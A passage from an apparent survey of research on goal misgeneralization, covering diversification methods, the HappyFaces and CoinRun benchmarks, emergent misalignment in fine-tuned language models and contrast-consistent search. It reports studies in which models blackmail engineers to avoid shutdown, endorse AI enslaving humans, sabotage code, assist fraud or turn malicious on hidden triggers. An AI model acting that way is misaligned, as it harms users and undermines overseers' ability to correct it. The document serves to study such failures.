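If the heads differ on only 1% of images, the bound rises to about 88,000 labels. That is far more than necessary, since one label on an image where the heads differ would show which is right, and 300 random images would probably include one. Still, random sampling would take about 300 labels, while deliberately choosing an image where the heads differ would take only one.

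### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, did reward outright disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate models in sequence. Model h₁ learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. Model h₂ then minimizes its loss on the labelled data plus α times the sum, over the unlabelled examples, of an agreement penalty:

A(h₁, h₂) = −log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)),

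where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose h₁ gives "one" a probability of 0.9 for an image of a 1 above a 0. If h₂ also gives 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If h₂ gives 0.1, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

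D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. If some rule is correct on both the training data and the new data, it must be among the rules that fit the training data. We don't know which of those rules it is, but h₁ cannot be wrong on the new data more often than it disagrees with the one it disagrees with most. Training h₂ is an attempt to find that most different rule, so how often h₁ and h₂ disagree on the new data also gives a rough estimate of how badly h₁ could fail.

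Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case. In that case, colour and shape both match the label in every training example, h₁ has learned colour, and colour and shape conflict in every unlabelled example. The h₂ that minimizes the loss then follows shape and ignores colour. The proof depends on having unlabelled data that contains the features in new combinations.

They also tried training both models at once. The two models were diverse, but both learned rules that were more complicated than necessary, and neither learned the simplest rule. Since nobody knows beforehand that the simplest rule is wrong, they preferred to train the models in sequence, which keeps that rule.

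### The two losses on the same images

Four rules fit the training set of double-digit images. If one model has already learned to follow the top digit, the methods differ in which rule they favour for the other model. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the two digits conflict. The table assumes that the two kinds of conflicting image, 1 above 0 and 0 above 1, are equally common, as are the two kinds of matching image. Mutual information is in bits.

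| Other model's rule | Mutual information with "top" at mix rates of 10%, 50% and 100% | Disagreement with "top" at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Bottom | 0.53, 0.00, 1.00 | 10%, 50%, 100% |
| Both | 0.76, 0.31, 0.00 | 5%, 25%, 50% |
| Either | 0.76, 0.31, 0.00 | 5%, 25%, 50% |

DivDis favours low mutual information, while D-BAT favours high disagreement. At mix rates of 10% and 50%, both methods correctly pick the bottom digit. At 100%, the bottom digit always gives the opposite answer to the top digit, so it has as much mutual information with the top digit as a copy would. "Both" has the lowest mutual information because it answers "zero" for every unlabelled image. The term for label proportions adds one bit to the loss for "both". If the weights are equal, "both", "bottom" and "top" then have the same loss, so the DivDis loss does not favour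 learning the bottom digit.

Pagliardini and colleagues raised this objection and called mutual information the wrong measure. In their test with straight-line classifiers, maximizing disagreement found the intended second rule, while minimizing mutual information found a diagonal compromise. However, all the unlabelled points in that test came from regions where the two rules conflict, a mix rate of 100%. In Lee and colleagues' toy task, the points come from all four regions, and minimizing mutual information gives the right answer.

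D-BAT has trouble at the other end. When few unlabelled images contain a conflict, most of them look like training images, and rewarding disagreement on those works against fitting the labels. A large network has a way round this, which is to learn to tell the two datasets apart and reverse its answers on the unlabelled one. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the datasets apart is easier than using a different feature. They kept the problem in check by lowering α, which ranged from 1 to one millionth across their experiments. (Benoit and colleagues later found both methods sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data.)

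### Results on images

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, every waterbird in the training set is over water and every landbird is over land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, where it did worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while standard training scored 7.0%, far below guessing, because the models it produced relied on the background.

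In the same test, two networks trained independently, without diversification, scored only 36.0% when the better one was selected by the same labelling procedure. Both had learned much the same wrong rule, so neither was a useful choice. With diversified heads, four labels gave better results than two methods of fine-tuning an ordinary network on 128 labels.

D-BAT's results depend on where the unlabelled data comes from:

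| Task | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test setting | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress, with a digit that matches it in training | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck, with a digit that matches it in training | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour detection at a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the car and truck task, "elsewhere" means digits joined to photographs of frogs, cats and other things. These images still separate the digit from the photograph, but without cars or trucks in them, most of the gain disappears. The tumour images are a more realistic test, because nobody constructed the correlation. DivDis scored 90.4% on them, against 86.7% for the best other method that Lee and colleagues compared. On photographs of household objects, D-BAT improved single models by less than the variation between runs.

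In all of these tests, someone still had to say which feature was intended. Pagliardini and colleagues kept the model that was more accurate of the two on labelled validation data. For the artificial tasks, that data included images in which the features conflicted.

Sometimes researchers use what they know earlier, when they assemble the unlabelled set. Lee and colleagues tried DivDis on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of whom already had a drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to spot the drain, which is useless for patients nobody has diagnosed yet. For patients without drains, DivDis raised the score from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gain is small. The researchers also made the unlabelled set half images with drains and half without, which they could do only because they already knew that drains were the problem.

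Diversification is mainly useful when the training set has no examples that break the correlation. On a dataset of celebrity faces whose training set does include some, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A method that retrains with more weight on misclassified examples reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on four features at once. They joined four small pictures into one image, with all four matching the label in training, and gave DivDis four heads. The best head for each picture scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on vehicles, compared with 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% for models trained directly on each picture. Even with a head for each feature, DivDis barely found the hardest one. With two heads, the scores for house numbers, clothing and vehicles were all lower. Lee and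 colleagues call the right number of heads crucial, but nobody knows how many features there are outside an artificial test.

### HappyFaces

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, released a benchmark for this kind of problem in 2022. It grew out of a toy model of wireheading, in which an AI gets rewards for images of smiling people with "happy" written on them and later becomes able to change the text. The AI can then write "happy" on a picture of someone who is not smiling, and the training rewards do not determine whether it should be rewarded for that.

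*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the resulting dataset, HappyFaces. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to use them to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. The score is the classifiers' average accuracy on a validation set with equal numbers of each combination.

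A score of 0.75 is close to chance, even though each classifier has only two possible answers. Half of the validation images have a matching face and word, and any rule that fits the training set gets those right. In the other half, the face and the word indicate opposite answers, so guessing between them is right half the time. The total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

An algorithm that learns one rule and submits it twice also scores 0.75, whatever the rule, because on every image where the word and the expression conflict, its answer is right for one and wrong for the other. For example, an ordinary network that reads only the word gets 100% on the word and 50% on the expression. An algorithm can therefore score 0.75 by fitting the training data without learning anything from the unlabelled images.

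Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. If the classifiers made no mistakes on matching images, a score of 0.925 means they were right on 85% of the conflicting ones. DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50%, as expected from the table of double-digit images. At that rate the two features are statistically independent, and the mutual-information penalty pushes the heads towards independence. At 10%, the correct pair of rules still has 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the penalty pushes the heads away from that pair.

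Low mix rates are the more important test because a system in use should notice a conflict while it is still rare. Aligned AI's eventual aim was to detect one from a single image, or even from an image that the system only predicts.

One commenter on the announcement thought the task was really clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled images to identify two of them, and build both classifiers from the remaining two. This would work on HappyFaces, but only because the images fall into four tidy groups that differ only in the two features of interest.

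Someone else asked how to stop entrants from cropping the images to train one classifier on the face and the other on the word. The reply was to ask people not to cheat this way, because they would be using their own knowledge of what the features are. The commenter who had suggested clustering answered that a buyer of a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. Both positions are sensible, because the benchmark tests whether an algorithm can find the features without help, while people building a real product should probably specify the features they know matter.

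### ACE and CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to the goal of an agent in a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. During training, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. In the test levels, the coin is in a random place.

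The team trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 new ones. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them, which is little better than the 55.50% achieved by a policy of moving and jumping to the right at random. The random policy does this well because the coin is often on the way. In one level the standard agent jumped past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

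The other agent used ACE, which stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The procedure had four steps:

1. The agent trained on the original levels, where it received rewards.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
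4. A person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the reward functions scored highly, and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of that reward.

This agent reached the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that received no human choice and pursued the average of the two rewards. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, which suggests that its goal had changed and that it wasn't just playing better on familiar levels.

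The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not report how well an agent trained on these levels with the true reward would do, so it is unclear how many misses come from a poor estimate of the reward and how many from monsters and lava.

A larger difficulty is that ACE is proprietary. The paper reports the algorithm's inputs and outputs, but not how it arrived at its two reward functions. The levels differ in many ways besides the position of the coin, and the paper doesn't explain why ACE selected the coin rather than, say, the arrangement of the monsters. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that a patent was pending. Armstrong told Kahn that the algorithm made good progress with half as many levels, and that the company wanted it to find the right objective on the first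 unfamiliar example.

### Trivial, rare and future divergences

These methods narrow a huge number of possible disagreements to those that occur in the unlabelled data, but they do not identify which of those are important. This hardly matters in the experiments, because the researchers built datasets in which the main conflict was the one they cared about.

Suppose that the double-digit images have a third feature, ink colour. In training, every "one" is blue and every "zero" is black. In the new images the ink colour varies at random, while the two digits conflict in only 1% of images. The ink colour depends on which pen someone happened to pick up, but the top digit is a dose of medicine. If one head follows the top digit, the ink colour disagrees with that head on 50% of the images and has no mutual information with it. The bottom digit disagrees with that head on 1% of the images and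 shares 0.92 bits with it. Both methods therefore choose ink colour for the other head, and people then use their label to decide whether ink colour matters.

A third head would not necessarily help. A head that used the bottom digit would add 0.92 bits of mutual information with the other two heads. A head that answered "one" only when the top digit is a 1 and the ink is blue would add 0.62, or 0.81 with the penalty for its uneven label proportions. Both figures are lower than 0.92, so DivDis would select this arbitrary combination of features it already has over the bottom digit, which could prevent an overdose.

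A sample of unlabelled data may not include rare conflicts between features. If two features conflict in one situation out of 10,000, a sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including a conflict, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 examples. Missing the conflict may not matter much for a spam filter, but for a system that controls something dangerous, that rare case may be the most important one.

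Features that will only diverge in the future are harder to find, because no amount of present data includes those cases. For example, no footage exists of a world with videos of happy people but no people, and a powerful system might be the first thing able to create one. For the same reason, today's unlabelled data gives no reason to consider Filan's reversal at some future length of the blockchain. That is helpful, but the data also gives no reason to consider a world without consciousness.

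Armstrong answers that a system's model of the world can substitute for unlabelled data. A system that understands video editing could work out, before seeing an example, that a video can exist without a happy person. This seems right, but a good model of the world can generate endless situations, most of them irrelevant, so the system still needs a way to choose among them.

Pagliardini and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they tried to construct unlabelled examples, rather than collect them, by altering training examples until the two models disagreed. This worked for points on a plane. They report that it doesn't work for images with deep networks, because one can nearly always find a tiny change that makes two networks disagree. Without a way to tell which disagreements are meaningful, a search for them mostly finds meaningless ones.

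### Finding the right candidate

These experiments mostly support Armstrong's view that getting the right candidate is harder than choosing among candidates. One label was enough to choose between two DivDis heads, and one choice between two images was enough for ACE. On Waterbirds, the same selection procedure scored 36.0% when the right candidate was missing. In the four-picture test, none of the heads was a good classifier of vehicles.

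The choice is easy partly because the tests involve only two candidates, which disagree on many examples, and the person labelling those examples knows the answer. With hundreds of candidates, or a question on which people disagree, choosing could be hard too.

Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation 2* (2026) that language models are good at weighing concepts against one another, but that this helps only if the concepts are correct and relevant. He tested the model Claude 5 Fable with a scene based on the story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong's version never mentions a chicken. One listener holds a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he is too small, pale and stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was human. It noticed the similarity to the Diogenes story but still didn't ask whether the fellow might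 be a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading, which was the purpose of the test. This is only one prompt, but it shows how sound reasoning about the wrong features can lead to the wrong answer.

Recent theoretical work uses disagreement to decide which examples people should label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) compares ways of removing *reasoning shortcuts*, which are rules that satisfy all of a system's logical constraints but misidentify the underlying concepts. If people label random examples, the number they need grows in proportion to |N|/|Δ|, where N is the set of all examples and Δ is the set on which the remaining rules disagree. If 10 examples in 1,000 reveal a disagreement, random labelling takes about 100 times as many labels as labelling only from those 10. A greedy strategy, which picks whichever label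 would eliminate the most shortcuts, usually does well, but the paper proves no worst-case guarantee for it.

Another line of work measures how hard it is to find the informative examples. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses a quantity called the disagreement coefficient:

θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of D(DIS(B(h*, r)))/r.

Here B(h*, r) is the set of hypotheses that differ from the true one, h*, in at most a share r of situations, and DIS is the set of situations on which at least two of those hypotheses disagree. D gives this set's share of all situations. If the coefficient is small, the region in which people still have to answer questions shrinks quickly as bad hypotheses are ruled out. But in this theory a hypothesis is good enough once its error is at most ε, where error depends only on how often the situations it gets wrong occur. A hypothesis can therefore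 be good enough and still make disastrous mistakes, as long as it errs in less than a share ε of situations.

Both papers assume a set of hypotheses is already available, and neither weights disagreements by how much people care about them. Armstrong is still working on that problem. In *Value generalisation 2*, he writes that algorithms will have to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar in a relevant way and select the relevant concepts for describing it. He is seeking money for a small team, and *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), published at the end of August, lists the team's planned outputs as rigorous solutions, demonstrations on toy problems and public benchmarks.

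## How the learner's own bias selects a feature

Ordinary training picks one of the many rules that fit the data, even if nobody has considered which one it should be. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) attributes the choice to the learner's inductive bias and to random effects such as the starting weights.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid where it gained a point for each apple and lost a point for each collision with a monster. Shields protected it but earned no points. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so "collect shields when there are monsters" and "always collect shields" produced much the same behaviour. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.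 An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem. The short episodes did contain some evidence for the intended rule, because apples earned rewards and shields never did, but an agent could score well without using it.

### The preference for simple features

The best-known part of a network's bias is a preference for simple features. In Pagliardini and colleagues' test with a digit joined to each car or truck, ordinary training did no better than chance once the digit no longer predicted the vehicle, as you would expect from a network that reads only the digit. Telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than telling a car from a truck. The network would learn the digit even if people cared only about the vehicle.

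*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that partly explains this preference. In a wide feedforward network, the rules that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large region of the space of possible weights. Roughly, a rule that needs only a few neurons leaves the other weights freer to vary, so many settings produce it. A search for any setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to land on one of them. It is still unclear whether this bias extends to all short programs, or how much it affects the optimization methods people use in practice.

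What counts as simple also depends on the network. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a measure such as the size of a model's weights only makes sense relative to a parametrization, so the choice of parametrization is part of the bias. Similarly, whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the language used to define them. Two architectures can therefore learn different features from the same images.

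Developers can weaken a model's preference for simple features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) found that repeating or varying the examples that a language model learns late in training reduced its simplicity bias and improved its mathematical reasoning. This should help when the intended feature is complex, but it doesn't favour that feature over other complex ones.

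### Diversification relies on the same bias

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested whether training several diverse hypotheses removes the problem, since the learner no longer has to settle on the one rule it favours. They used DivDis and D-BAT, which both push hypotheses to disagree on unlabelled data. They assumed that someone would always pick the best hypothesis afterwards, so any failure had to come from the hypotheses themselves.

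They first varied the mix rate. With linear classifiers, D-BAT found the intended rule when that rule conflicted with the first model's rule on every unlabelled point, and DivDis found it when the two conflicted on half the points. When the rules conflict on only half the points, D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the exact reverse of the first model's rule, and this reversed rule gets every training point wrong. A penalty for agreement can therefore pull a model away from the training data as well as from the first model.

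The same thing happened with digits joined to cars and trucks. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the weight of the diversity term or the number of hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy. Benoit and colleagues suggest blending the two methods' losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. Both suggestions are sensible, but it is hard to estimate how often the intended feature conflicts with a spurious one without knowing what the two features are.

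They also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose a test set D has |D| examples, each with two possible labels. Their Proposition 2 states that there can be 2|D| − 1 hypotheses, no two of which agree on more than half of the examples, and none of which is right on more than half. A set of four images is enough to show how this is possible:

| Hypothesis | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
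|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| E | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| F | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| G | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

With two labels, two hypotheses agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Any two rows of the table agree on two images or on none, so these seven hypotheses are as diverse as the condition requires. Yet the best of them is no more accurate than a coin toss. With 1,000 images, there could be 1,999 such hypotheses.

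The proposition proves only that such a set exists, not that training would find it. In practice, two hypotheses are often enough, so something besides diversity must lead the second one to a sensible rule. Benoit and colleagues concluded that this is the learner's bias. They measured how well the hypotheses from both methods suited the network that learned them, and found that even the later ones were rules the network tended to learn anyway.

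If so, changing the network should change the results, and it did. The team ran both methods with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on the Waterbirds photographs and on Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office items in several styles. The second-best network was 10 to 20 points worse than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which network would work, since the one with the highest ImageNet score did badly in every case.

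Training more hypotheses did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the worst group with two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and did worse with 64 hypotheses. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' four-picture test, which needed more than two heads because it had four features to find. Extra heads help when there are more features than heads, but they don't help a network find a feature it is biased against learning.

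A last experiment showed that there isn't even a best network for a given training set. Benoit and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, which gave the true labels. They then took two spurious rules, one that suits a plain fully connected network (an MLP) and one that suits ResNet18, a standard image network. In the training images, both rules agreed with the true labels. There were two versions of the unlabelled data. In each, one spurious rule was always wrong and the other was right half the time. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy:

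| Spurious rule that is always wrong in the unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that suits the MLP | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that suits ResNet18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns the spurious rule that suits its architecture, and the second model learns to disagree with the first. The second model arrives at the true labels only if the first model's rule is the one that is always wrong. The team built this case to make the effect as large as possible, and tested only D-BAT. Still, the training images and intended labels stayed the same, and the choice of unlabelled images alone determined which architecture did well and which was close to chance.

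### Narrow and broad lessons in language models

Language models have a much richer bias because pretraining on human writing gives them concepts of people, roles and motives. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow task, the examples fit both a narrow lesson about the task and a broad one about what kind of assistant the model is.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can learn a broad lesson from narrow training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying it was insecure. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The 20% comes from eight selected questions,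 and Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Models fine-tuned on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. What a model learns therefore depends on both the code and what it implies about whoever would write it.

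A model trained on insecure code can learn to be malicious in general, even though learning only to write insecure code would fit the data, because the broad solution is easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found, as summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), that the broad one is more stable, reaches a lower loss, and has more influence on the model's predictions about pretraining text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid broad misalignment by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules. They found no run that learned the advice equally well and was meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere.

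Pretraining plausibly explains why the broad lesson is so easy to learn. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also got it from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries little information, which suggests that the model already had a concept of malicious behaviour and only needed a push towards it. Inside GPT-4o, they found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of similar features in four open models. The pretraining documents that best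 matched these features were often stories about villains and domination.

Not everyone accepts the persona explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model inferred a bad character from bad content, the format should matter much less. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of response length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so there may be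 several broad lessons instead of one.

### Trying to narrow the lesson

Developers can try to keep a model from generalizing bad training data too broadly by adding good examples. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 benign samples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show why such a result can mislead.

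In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. That model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

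The good examples narrowed the lesson in the wrong way. The model learned something like "be malicious when the sea comes up", which keeps the broad concept of malice and ties it to a feature unrelated to morality. People would hope for it to learn only that "these recipes are poisonous" or, better, to learn no bad lesson at all.

Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look appropriate, then removes it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Their instruction was to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler. With the training instruction, nearly all answers did. Many also did with the opposite instruction,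 never to adopt unexpected characters, so the wording had become the trigger regardless of its meaning.

### Teaching reasons

The results are more encouraging when developers use the same tendency to teach something good. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

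The researchers first trained the assistant on about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in which it always declined to misbehave. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of situation, using instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values and explain its choice, and trained it on these responses without the instructions. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

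In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a unit of text slightly shorter than a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like situations. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit, which covered behaviour unlike either dataset. The audit result matters more, because a model can do well on tests that resemble its training by learning only how to behave in such tests.

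Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons in the responses. Their experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons. When they skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could also have corrected bad advice or changed the tone.

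The team also changed the model's prior about how AI systems behave before it was trained to act as an assistant. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, neither of which dealt specifically with blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining, which includes science fiction where many AIs behave badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

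A developer can therefore deliberately shift a language model's bias a long way. The effective method seems to be making the intended lesson the easiest explanation of varied examples, rather than adding more examples of the intended action. But Kutasov and colleagues found their best datasets by trying many variants and measuring the results, and they say they don't fully understand why some worked. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. Two months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described further failures by frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

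### Predicting what a model will learn

Trial and error is expensive and reveals a side effect only after training has caused it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can tell in advance how training on one value will affect others. They drew 66 values from Claude's constitution and had enough data to train on 49 of them with both of two methods. One method trained a model to prefer the response that better fits the value, using 4,000 pairs per value. The other trained it to imitate responses that fit the value. The team used four base models and trained a separate copy for each value and method.

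They then tested every copy in about 11,000 scenarios where two values conflict. If a is how often the original model acts on value v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is how often it does so after training on v₁, the transfer from v₁ to v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

Suppose a model acts on honesty in 60% of relevant scenarios. If training on kindness raises the rate to 80%, the transfer is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the gap to 100%. If training lowers the rate to 30%, the transfer is −0.5.

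To predict these numbers, the team represented each value in several ways and checked whether values with similar representations had high transfer. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation). The best methods used measurements taken from inside the model before training, and reached 0.45. One of them, for example, recorded how the model's internal activity differed between responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. Two values can therefore seem similar to people but have little effect on each other in training.

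A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. Similarity is the same in both directions and transfer isn't, so some error is unavoidable, but Liu and colleagues calculated that the best possible symmetrical prediction would still reach 0.89. The measure is already useful for comparing plans. The team trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values to try to push the model off course. Models trained on sets whose values had similar internal representations recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between written descriptions was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

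Li and colleagues forecast emergent misalignment by measuring how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is this strong partly because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of the network that predicted best. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the models' internal activity before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

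Nadaf found that the first step of training predicts later changes well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But most of this reflects how easily the model's answer to each question shifts under any training, so the prediction is of little use for telling which lesson the model is learning. In Nadaf's experiments, the first step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. After full training, however, the model trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as the one trained without that purpose.

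A developer can therefore roughly predict which values will move together and which prompts are most at risk. These forecasts cover only values or prompts that the researchers had already chosen to examine. Li and colleagues also kept only prompts that a model instructed to be evil had answered harmfully. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident. To forecast it, someone would first have had to think of asking a model trained on insecure code what it would do as ruler of the world.

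## Testing candidates for logical consistency

Another way to pick out one feature is to describe its structure well enough for a program to search for it. The best-documented attempt is a search for what a language model represents as true, which can differ from the answers it gives. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may give wrong answers that the raters can't detect. Truth is only one of the many features a model represents, and people can't label it on questions they can't answer themselves. But it has an unusual structure, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.

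### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this into a procedure called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It needs a list of yes-or-no questions without answers, and access to a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it reads a text. The model itself stays the same. The procedure has five steps:

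1. Turn each question q into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
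4. Train a probe, a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number p between 0 and 1.
5. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The hope is that p will be the probability that a text is true. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

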